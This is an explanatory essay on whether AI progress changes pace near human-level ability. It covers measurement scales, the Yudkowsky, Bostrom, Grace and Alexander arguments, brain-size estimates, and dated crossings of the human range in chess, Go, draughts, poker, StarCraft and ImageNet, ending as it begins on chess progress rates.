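# Whether human-level capability is a special point in AI progress

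## What would make human level a special point?

Human level would be a special point in the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) if machines improved at a different rate as they approached, matched and passed human abilities than they did at other stages. Whether this happens affects how much warning people would get. If machines take decades to go from the skill of an ordinary worker to that of the best one, employers and governments can watch and adjust. If it takes months, the first useful machine in a field arrives shortly before one that outperforms everyone in it.

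Human level would be special in a strict sense if the progress curves for many different tasks bent there, whatever the year in which AI reached it. A progress curve plots some measure of AI ability against time, research effort or training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a system), and a bend is a lasting change in the curve's slope. The human range on a task runs from the ability of a weak or beginning human to that of the best human. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, conservatively puts this range in chess at ratings from about 800 to 2800.

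### Four claims

Discussions of the subject often run four claims together:

- The human range is narrow.
- AI crosses the human range quickly.
- Progress stalls at the top of the range.
- Progress accelerates once AI has passed it.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) drew the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a line that starts at the mouse and extends far past both. Whether the human range is narrow depends heavily on what the line measures. AI Impacts distinguishes performance, which is how well a mind does things, from development effort, which is how hard it is to build a machine that does them that well. The range could be wide in performance but narrow in effort. A record of engineers needing little extra work or compute to turn a beginner-level program into a champion would be evidence that it is narrow in effort.

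To test whether AI crosses the human range quickly, we can record when it first matched a beginner, a median player, an expert and the best human, then compare the intervals between those dates with the time it took to reach beginner level. Without this comparison, a short crossing proves little, because everything in a fast-moving field happens quickly. AI can cross a narrow range quickly even if its rate of progress doesn't change, but the crossing can still take decades if progress is slow.

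For AI to stall at human level, progress would have to slow there, with the best systems staying close to the level of the best humans for longer than their earlier gains predict. The slowdown would have to appear in several tasks where AI reached human level in different years, and on measures that allow scores above those of the best humans. If the best people already score 100% on an exam, any system that keeps improving will appear to stall there because it can't score higher.

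Human level would mark an acceleration if AI progressed faster after reaching it than the earlier trend predicted. The usual argument for this is about the level of a skilled AI researcher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress will then be much faster. Another argument doesn't depend on AI improving AI. According to *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, Einstein was only a bit better than other top physicists at seeing deep connections, yet accomplished much more. If that pattern holds for AI, scientific results would accelerate sharply even though reasoning ability kept improving at the same rate as before.

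### The same progress on two scales

The Einstein example already depends on what goes on the vertical axis. Chess shows the problem exactly, because a formula links two ways of measuring a player. An Elo rating is a score for players of a game, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 76%. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. A beginner is 2,000 points below a world champion, and the formula gives the beginner about one point in 100,000 games.

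Now take seven invented chess programs, released one a year, each 200 points stronger than the last, and a human champion rated 2800.

| Year | Elo rating | Gain in rating | Expected score against the champion | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2200 | – | 3% | – |
| 2 | 2400 | 200 | 9% | 6 |
| 3 | 2600 | 200 | 24% | 15 |
| 4 | 2800 | 200 | 50% | 26 |
| 5 | 3000 | 200 | 76% | 26 |
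| 6 | 3200 | 200 | 91% | 15 |
| 7 | 3400 | 200 | 97% | 6 |

In rating points, nothing changes at human level. In expected score, progress speeds up until the programs equal the champion and slows down afterwards. The champion's level looks special only because the score is measured against the champion; against a player rated 2400, the steep part would fall around year 2. The program's odds of winning go from about 32 to 1 against to 32 to 1 in favour, roughly tripling every year, so on a linear axis the curve seems to take off just after the program passes the champion. All three measures would rank the programs in the same order.

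The psychologist Stevens (1946) gave the standard account of measurement scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values carries information, so any transformation that preserves the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts. Open Measure's *Ordinal Scale (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces Stevens's examples of ordinal scales, including mineral hardness and scales of intelligence. A bend in a curve depends on the size of the steps, which an ordinal scale does not define.

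Most measures of AI are more like the scale of mineral hardness than like Celsius. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for AI) of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 points means that a new model solved 60 more problems. The model may be much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that solves 60 similar problems, and the score alone doesn't show which. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, applies the argument to the two most-watched summaries of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes by pooling many benchmarks, has risen in nearly a straight line. The time horizon, which the evaluator METR defines as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the two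 show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, since each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes roughly doubles its horizon.

Measuring progress in minutes gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. As Lewis points out, that single version change added more minutes than all previous progress combined. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of about 1.3.

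Some evidence stays the same however the ability axis is stretched. The number of years between the first program to match a median player and the first to beat the champion doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of ability levels and the dates they were reached. A complete standstill also remains a standstill. But stretching the axis can change whether progress seems to slow down or speed up, and whether the human range looks narrow. Claims about these need a scale whose units are meaningful for the purpose at hand, such as winning odds, hours of work or money.

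Whether progress bends at human level also depends on the horizontal axis. If investors triple their spending on AI in some field once it gets close to human level there, ability plotted against years will bend upward, but ability plotted against compute may stay straight. A claim about a bend therefore needs to specify the measure of ability and whether the other axis is time, compute or effort. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* specifies both. It reports that the best score on the group's index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, with the break in April 2024. The break could have come from AI itself or from the choice of benchmarks.

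### Percentiles, standard deviations and effective compute

Elo ratings need opponents, so people more often report exam results as a percentile, the share of test-takers whom a model outscores. Percentiles compress differences at the top of the range. Converting them to standard deviations (SDs) from the average corrects this, assuming that ability follows a bell curve. The 50th percentile is at 0 SDs, the 84th at 1, the 97.7th at 2 and the 99.9th at about 3.1. A model that rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th overtakes 34% of test-takers, but an equal rise in SDs from there takes it to the 97.7th and past only 14% more. Steady progress in SDs therefore looks like a stall just below the best humans when it is reported in percentiles. The best person in a million is about 4.75 SDs above the average, and the whole range from 3.1 to 4.75 SDs fits inside the last tenth of a percentile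 point.

The bell curve is an assumption, however. Lewis notes that on a classical IQ test, the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test-makers fit the ranks to a bell curve. The size of a standard deviation (SD) also depends on the group measured, so one SD among professional programmers is a different amount of skill from one SD among all adults.

The other axis is effective compute, which combines two sources of improvement in models, more compute and better algorithms. It is the amount of compute an older method would need to match a model's performance. If a new method needs 10^24 operations to reach a performance that took an older one 3 × 10^24, the new run's effective compute is 3 × 10^24 operations in units of the older method. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance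 had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated a factor of about six a year by combining its trend in capabilities with data on training compute.

The two estimates use different measures of performance, and effective compute has a deeper problem as a concept. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the measured gain from algorithms depends strongly on the size of the training run and on which older algorithm is used as the reference. Many apparent gains from new algorithms may come from growth in compute, which has increased by a factor of about 4.1 a year for notable models. Plotting progress against effective compute can therefore stretch or compress the curve, so a bend in that curve needs the same scrutiny as a bend in a benchmark score.

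Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can also be measured by their pretraining loss, which is their error in predicting text during the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and stresses that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Loss is precise, but it can't be compared with the human range unless somebody measures people on the same prediction task. The time horizon does involve people, because it measures tasks by how long people take to do them. However, it doesn't show where a model ranks among people, and it depends on whom the evaluator timed. Lewis observes that a two-hour task might have come out as one hour with an abler group or four with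 a weaker one.

### Which human, and at what?

People vary widely in any given cognitive ability, which is the first problem with the phrase "human-level intelligence" listed in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* In chess, the phrase could mean any rating within a 2,000-point range. The human baseline on a benchmark, the score used to represent "human", often comes from whoever was easy to recruit. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) mention graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers, and attribute contradictory headlines partly to this way of choosing people. They cite models that scored 85–88% on PhD-level science questions, where domain experts scored about 70%, and agents that reached only 50–70% of human performance on other tasks.

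Romero and colleagues' remedy is to grade each question by the share p of the world's population that could answer it, with level = −log_B(p). If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. "Human level" then means a position within a stated population. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world on these questions, so they estimated the levels partly by having a language model extrapolate from groups that did take the tests, such as pupils in international school surveys.

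"Human-level" is also ambiguous about cost. AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that a machine that does a person's job for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one sense but irrelevant to the labour market. The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 used a strict definition, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

A machine's abilities are also uneven, far above people's at some tasks and below them at others. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, inferred that by the time an AI had the full set of human skills, it would be well past human level in many of them, as computers already were in arithmetic. *Relative ability*, a reference article on AI alignment, similarly advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it implies a human-style balance of abilities. The article also distinguishes superhuman play from optimal play.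 Perfect tic-tac-toe is optimal but not superhuman, because people can play it perfectly too, and a program that reaches that level stops improving because no better play is possible.

Because AI's capabilities are uneven, it has no single date of reaching human level, and this can hide a slowdown at that level from forecasters. Suppose that progress on every task stalled for five years at the level of the best human. If AI reached that level on different tasks in years scattered over half a century, average performance across all the tasks could still rise quite smoothly.

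## Why would AI cross the human range quickly, and does the argument hold?

The argument for a quick crossing starts from how alike human brains are. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, used anatomy to justify drawing the village idiot beside Einstein on a scale of intelligence. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to minor tuning. Yudkowsky held that the "brain-design-distance" between a chimpanzee and the village idiot is far greater than the one between the village idiot and Einstein. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

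In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI progress to a railway on which human-level machine intelligence is one stop and superhuman intelligence is the next, a short way down the track. He says the train might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". The book includes a version of Yudkowsky's line, and in the caption Bostrom predicts that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human.

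The reasoning has four steps:

1. Healthy human brains share one design.
2. Evolution took far longer to arrive at that design than to produce the differences among the people who have it.
3. Engineers will find the same things hard: a lot of work where evolution needed a lot of time, and little where it needed little.
4. So a machine as able as a weak human needs only a little more engineering to become as able as the best human.

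Yudkowsky and Bostrom leave step 3 unstated, but the conclusion depends on it.

Step 1 has good support from genetics. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered complex adaptations, which need many genes working together. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Genes that help only in that combination would almost never bring a benefit, so natural selection wouldn't spread them. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one gene at a time. If gene B works only alongside gene A, B has a real advantage only once nearly everyone has A. By the time an adaptation depends on dozens of genes, the whole species has some version of it, except individuals in whom a mutation has disabled it. So Einstein can't have had complex mental machinery that other people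 lacked, only a lucky combination of small variants. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides had used the same reasoning in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) to reconcile a universal human nature with each person's genetic uniqueness.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay found exceptions. Gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A, as long as B doesn't harm those without A. Selection for B is then only five times weaker. Some variants also survive indefinitely because they help their carriers only while rare. These exceptions allow for somewhat more complicated inherited differences, but not for geniuses to have a different kind of brain.

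As far as dates go, Step 2 is hard to dispute. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, and the ancestors of humans and mice separated tens of millions of years before that. By contrast, the differences between weak and strong human thinkers can arise within one family.

### Three readings of one line

Yudkowsky's line has no units, and people have taken three different claims from it:

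- There is a lot of room above the best humans.
- Little design effort separates a machine at the level of a weak human from one at the level of the best.
- Little calendar time separates them.

Most of *My Childhood Role Model* is about how much room there is above human intelligence. Yudkowsky put planet-sized computers towards the right-hand end of his scale, and stressed that the brain is badly suited to scientific work. If an important insight takes five minutes, somebody who had them continuously for 16 hours a day would have 5,760 a month. This is a reason to think that minds could be far better than Einstein's, but it isn't evidence about how hard it is to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

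In another passage, which Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky makes the claim about calendar time explicit. He describes AI slowly passing the mouse and the chimpanzee while people still call it dumb because it can't speak fluently or write scientific papers. Then it goes from just below the village idiot to above Einstein in a month or so. Part of this jump is an illusion, because people who regard everything below human level as equally dumb won't notice an AI's progress until it reaches the human range, even if it has been improving steadily.

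None of the three claims implies the others. Even if AI could eventually far surpass Einstein, it might still need fifty years to reach his level. The size of a design change also doesn't determine how long it takes, since that depends on whether anyone thinks of it and how many engineers work on it.

Bostrom also gave reasons for a quick crossing that don't depend on human brains being alike. They start from a simple equation:

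rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance, which is how hard a system is to improve, might fall around human level for any of three reasons. Programmers might be missing one key insight, so that their system jumps from well below human level to well above it when they find it. A system might also have a specialised part and a general reasoning part, and always use whichever gives the better answer. The general part could then improve for years with no visible effect until it overtook the specialised part, after which the whole system would improve at the general part's pace. Finally, a machine might learn to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, and absorb the Library of Congress within weeks.

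A missing insight or an overtaking subsystem could produce a jump at any level, so neither makes human level special. The library example does make it special, because people wrote the books for human readers. But Bostrom's example applies only if the AI reaches human level before it has read or digested the material. Language models train on vast amounts of human writing from the start, so they got much of this gain while still below human level. Bostrom presented all of these as possibilities and did not rule out a slow transition.

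### Better designs and better copies

Step 3 is the weak point. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) accepted that human brains are nearly identical but denied that engineers can learn anything about their own task from this. The smartest people may just have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else.

Grace's example is a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which can't yet keep up with the slowest car in the yard. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the owner wrongly expects the home-made car to be going as fast as a rocket car soon after it gets to two miles an hour. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all of the design work in a fast one, so an afternoon of tinkering may fix it. The home-made car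 contains hardly any of that work, and turning it into a rocket car could take two centuries.

Similarity between two brains does not show that AI would need little work to get from the level of one to the level of the other. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but machines passed the cognitive level of dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that they were about to pass the living.

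Grace also explained why people would differ widely in intelligence however hard it is to design. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and selection gradually removes them. The population settles at the point where the two processes balance. Grace describes this in words, but the simplest model of it is short:

average number of harmful mutations per person = U / s

U is the number of new harmful mutations per person in each generation, and s is the fraction by which each one reduces its carrier's surviving offspring. To illustrate with invented numbers, if U is 1 and s is 1%, the average person carries 100 harmful mutations. This number varies by chance between people, with an SD of about √100, or 10. If each mutation lowers IQ by 1.5 points, the mutations alone produce an SD of 15 points, the same SD that IQ tests use.

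This calculation doesn't depend on how hard a brain is to design. A brain that took evolution a million years to develop would show the same spread as one that took a billion, given the same mutation rate, selection and harm per mutation. The width of the human range therefore isn't evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind.

Grace's caveat is that the spread in human intelligence would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing the next small improvement. AI Impacts gives two examples of other causes of human variation that would also be informative. If human intelligence is rising quickly because of new improvements in the brain's architecture, such improvements can't be very hard to find. If people become much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, scaling up a machine should also make a large difference.

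Grace's reply removes a reason for expecting a quick crossing but gives no reason for expecting a slow one. It even describes a case in which the crossing would be quick. A program that performs badly because of a bug, or because its developers stopped training it early, is like a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, and it may need only an afternoon's work. In the invented example above, a person with no harmful mutations would be 10 SDs above average, so engineers who had something as good as the human design could far surpass the best living person just by repairing it. We can't tell from the similarity of human brains whether engineers have a broken copy of a good design or a working copy of a poor one.

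### How widely do people differ?

AI Impacts also questioned whether the human range is small. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers are said to differ by a similar factor, although this is disputed. In one year of the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. Physical performance also varies widely even though human bodies share one design. The fastest people are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

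AI Impacts suggests, based on such multiples, that the range from mediocre to genius is many times larger than the whole range below mediocre. But it acknowledges that differences this large may not be common, and that they may come from training, non-cognitive skills or a mixture of loosely related abilities. Most of the examples also compare people already skilled enough to be in the field, which leaves out much of the population.

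Output can also exaggerate differences in ability, because small advantages multiply. Suppose that producing a good scientific paper takes eight skills, and that output is proportional to their product. A researcher who is a third better than a colleague at each skill will produce about ten times as much, since (4/3)^8 is about 10. Shockley's tenfold gap could therefore come from modest differences in ability. The Putnam scores can't show how far the winner is from an average adult, because the questions are so hard that good mathematics students and people who can't add can both score zero.

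Even a perfect measure of the spread in human performance would not show how much effort it takes AI to cross it. More direct evidence comes from AI Impacts, which found that programs took decades to go from amateur to champion level in several board games.

### Four explanations for a wide range

The blogger Scott Alexander accepted the argument for a quick crossing and repeated it in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), but then found AI Impacts' record of games convincing too. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, published on Slate Star Codex in August 2017, he weighed four ways of reconciling the two.

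Alexander thought harmful mutations could explain why people differ, but not why those differences should be large compared with the gap between people and animals. An average person still seems far closer to Einstein than to a mouse.

Perhaps, then, the human brain is built for other things and plays chess only by a clumsy workaround. Alexander compares it to a powerful computer that a child's parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. If the child builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, it manages only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. Similarly, a brain that calculates very quickly to catch a ball struggles to multiply two-digit numbers. Weak chess players would be relying on the slow workaround, while masters would have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. On this explanation, human ability should vary widely at chess and arithmetic,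 but narrowly at things that brains evolved to do. Alexander's counterexample is driving, which relies on evolved abilities such as recognising objects and coordinating movement. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

The next explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. A self-driving car could react far faster than people but cope far worse with ice or a stray animal, so that its average ability falls within the human range. Alexander accepted that this happens, but found it surprising that the average of very high and very low abilities would fall within the human range so often.

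Alexander's preferred explanation is that humans may be so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is enormous, as Hofstadter's objection implied. This means giving up the original drawing. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On these figures, a project that gains four points a year passes the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50. At this constant rate, it spends three-quarters of the 50 years inside the human range.

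The figures are invented, and Alexander found only rough evidence for them. One measure that relates brain size to body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee when measured as a difference (5 against 2), but smaller when measured as a ratio (a factor of 3 against 5). Brain volume has clearer units. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, while the smallest of those brains was at least 550 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. Volume probably understates how much people vary, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without shrinking it.

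AI could still cross a wide range quickly. Alexander points out that if evolution produced such an enormous advance over chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but which its makers could enlarge by adding more hydrogen. Step 3 of the original argument then implies that engineers would cross the human range quickly even though it is wide. But he noted that this did not match the AI of 2017, when improving a chess engine or self-driving car still took a lot of work.

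### Could small adjustments produce an Einstein?

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a 2024 defence of the original argument, treats the brain as a trained system. It argues that Einstein's brain had slightly different hyperparameters from an ordinary physics professor's and did not need three times as much training. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before learning begins. In an AI model they include the size of the network and how quickly it learns; in a brain, genes play a similar part.

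The essay compares a brain whose settings are 6.4 SDs above average with one at 5.4 SDs. Doubling a model's training compute seems a bigger change than the difference between these two brains. Yet according to the essay, doubling the compute of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, probably wouldn't turn the equivalent of a great physics professor into an Einstein. It suggests that either abilities cascade at around the level of genius or brains gain more from scaling up than transformers do.

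There are other possible explanations for Einstein. One, discussed in a footnote to the essay, is that the ordinary human brain could do what his did, but evolution held most people back because unusually reflective people had fewer children. Einstein would then have escaped this handicap. The essay's objection is that other leading physicists should have escaped it too, and Einstein still did much better. A reader suggested that evolution never tuned people for abstract physics at all. Developers do tune AI models for abstract reasoning, so there may be no comparable gain left for them to get from a small adjustment. Another reader pointed out that Einstein's achievements reflect being first. A researcher slightly ahead of everyone else makes the discoveries that nobody has made yet, so those discoveries are a poor measure of absolute ability.

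A small adjustment can also be very hard to find. On a bell curve, about one person in 30 million is above 5.4 SDs and about one in 13 billion is above 6.4, so random search would need more than 400 times as many tries to find Einstein's settings as to find the professor's. Engineers can search much more efficiently than that, but the closeness of two brains doesn't show how hard it would be for engineers to get from one to the other. Grace's reply also applies here. Einstein's example suggests that tuning is effective in a design that already works, and a machine needs such a design before it can benefit.

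### What brain size suggests about compute

Brain size allows a numerical estimate of how much a mind gains from scale. Ryan Greenblatt made one in June 2025 in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* People whose brains are one SD larger than average have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher. One SD of brain size is about 12% of volume, so a tenfold increase contains this many SDs:

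ln 10 / ln 1.12 ≈ 20

Multiplying 20 by 0.3 gives a gain of 6 SDs of IQ for a brain ten times as large. If training compute is proportional to brain size, ten times the compute would also add 6 SDs, which is more than the gap between an average person and the best in a million.

The result depends on how brain size translates into compute. AI developers who train models efficiently divide extra compute between a larger network and more data, so ten times the compute trains a network only about 3.2 times as large. That halves the estimate to 3 SDs. Larger brains may also have more synapses (connections between nerve cells) for their size. If the number of synapses grows with the square of volume, a 12% larger brain has 25% more of them, and the estimate is again about 3 SDs. For growth halfway between proportional and squared, Greenblatt gives 5 SDs, although the same formula yields about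 4.

The range from 2 SDs below average to 4.75 SDs above, the level of the best person in a million, is 6.75 SDs wide. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. With these two figures, we can calculate how long AI would take to cross the range at different rates of gain. The bottom row uses the rate Greenblatt derived mainly from language models' exam results.

| IQ gain per tenfold effective compute | Increase in effective compute needed | Time needed |
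|---|---|---|
| 6 SDs | 13-fold | 1 year |
| 3 SDs | 180-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1 SD | 5.6 million-fold | 5.7 years |

Even with the most generous figure, AI would take about a year to cross the human range, compared with a month in Yudkowsky's passage. Crossing it in a month would require effective compute to grow much faster than it did in 2025.

The correlation between brain size and IQ may also exaggerate the effect of size itself. Ageing shrinks the brain but also lowers IQ in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better made. On the other hand, the correlation could understate the gains from scaling AI, because a person with a larger brain doesn't get more experience to learn from, whereas developers can enlarge a model and its training data together. Greenblatt gives the brain estimate little weight compared with the record of AI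 models, but raises the overall guess somewhat because of it.

This also involves a long extrapolation. Nearly everyone is within 3 SDs of the average brain size, and the largest brains in that range have only twice the volume of the smallest. Chimpanzees can be used to test the extrapolation beyond that range. By Alexander's figures, a chimpanzee's brain is a little under a third the size of a man's. At 6 SDs per tenfold difference in size, that would be worth about 3 SDs, which puts the chimpanzee at an IQ in the 50s. But people with IQs in the 50s can generally talk, and no chimpanzee can. Design evidently matters much more than size between the two species, whereas the gain from a bigger human brain comes within a design that already works. The comparison supports step 1 of the original argument and also Grace's reply to it.

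### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism", but defended the chart. He said that the gap was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released by OpenAI in 2024. He added that he had won a bet on the subject against peers who took the other side.

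People then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always read the chart as a claim about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's level, and they didn't see how the language models of 2025 could have refuted that. Yudkowsky settled this part of the dispute by explaining that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, not about how much room there is above Einstein.

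How bad the mistake was depends on what the forecast had been. Five years is short compared with the seventy before it, and some people considered the chart largely vindicated. Others recalled that Yudkowsky, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, had predicted a sudden gain in capability at some point in AI development, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Five years is far longer than that, but AI might not yet have reached the point he had in mind, so the slow progress of language models could not by itself refute his prediction.

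Another defence of the chart was that language models are the wrong kind of machine to test it with. Some people blamed their slow progress on learning by imitation. Others argued that the models make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous store of knowledge, and that performance rises more slowly with knowledge than with intelligence. They pointed out that a person gets much better at Go or chess from a thousand games, while a program needs vastly more. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because games that a program plays against itself are almost free, so developers have had little reason to make programs learn from fewer of them, and because the networks are far smaller than a brain. The defence also makes the chart hard to test, since if a slow crossing is enough to show that a machine wasn't really intelligent, no crossing can count against the chart.

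Yudkowsky's 7% is a share of calendar time, and the share of effort is much larger. If total training compute grew as fast as it did for notable models, it increased more than a thousandfold in five years, and those years account for over 99% of all the compute ever used to train AI up to that point. The companies that paid for the computers spent far more on the crossing than on everything before it. The same five years cover only about three orders of magnitude. Orders of magnitude are the useful unit for a forecaster extending a steady exponential trend, because each takes about the same time.

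## How long did AI take to cross the human range in chess, Go and other tasks?

In 2020 AI Impacts published short histories of AI performance on several tasks, giving dates for when a machine first matched a human beginner and when one first matched or passed the best human. Machines took between 20 and 50 years to get from the first point to the second in chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft, but only three years in classifying photographs.

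### Dating the crossings

Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, from 1957 to 2006. They were in that range as soon as they could play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Alex Bernstein's 1957 program was the first to play complete games, and a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a machine at beginner level, a rating of about 800, in that year. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources, so the start date is less certain than the end date. In 2006 the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The highest human rating until then was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov over six games in 1997, but one short match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player.

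Magnus Carlsen raised the human record to 2882 in 2014. AI Impacts thinks the record would probably be lower without chess engines, because top players learn from them. The higher record doesn't change the date when AI passed the top of the human range, because Rybka's rating was above both Kasparov's record and Carlsen's.

AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). The paper counts from 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a program on television that could easily beat novices. It stops at 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games against the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook took the title without having beaten Tinsley, so a program had come close to the best player by 1994 but had not clearly passed him.

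AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go, though the start date is uncertain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and had no evidence to fix the year more exactly. Grace chose 2017 as the end date. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and in October a newer version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, an 89% win rate is a lead of about 363 points, so the October version was stronger than Ke Jie unless the May version was more than 363 points weaker than him. In that case, the May version would be expected to win fewer than 11% of its games against him.

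Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time. The game came out in 1998, and people who write StarCraft programs said privately that a program able to beat a new player had been possible from the start. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. This put AlphaStar at a high professional level, but not clearly above the best human. The comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

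*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used the same template, adds limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The project counts 18 years from Loki, a better-than-average program from 1997, to Cepheus, an unbeatable one from 2015. Being unbeatable is a stricter standard than being better than the best human. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, and ending the count there would shorten the crossing to about ten years.

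AI crossed the human range quickly, in about three years, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A system gets five guesses at what each photograph shows, and its error rate is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people tried the task without training, and their median error rate was 19%. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. The top of the human range was 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories, and a network beat that in 2015 with 4.5%.

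Both marks rest on very few people. Nobody competes at labelling photographs, so 5.1% is one diligent person's score and is weak evidence of what the most talented person could do after years of practice. The crossing was also quick under the different marks used in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which were twice the trained person's error and half of it. It took four years, from 2013 to 2017.

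| Task | Entered the human range | Reached the upper mark | Years from first attempt to entry | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 4–5 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 0 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | under 19 | over 30 |
| Limit hold 'em | 1997 (above average) | 2015 | over 14 | 18 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 0 | about 21 |
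| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (one trained person) | over 14 | 3 |

In the board games, programs spent far longer inside the human range than they took to reach it. Only image classification had the long approach and short crossing that Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein implies. The board games differ partly because beginners at chess are very weak. A program that knows the rules and looks a move or two ahead already plays about as well as they do, whereas a program that sorts photographs badly is worse than any sighted adult.

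### Did chess progress change pace at the champion's level?

Chess has the best data for finding a bend. AI Impacts' figures give a rate of progress on each side of the best human:

below: (2902 − 800) / 49 years ≈ 43 points a year

above: (3558 − 2902) / 14 years ≈ 47 points a year

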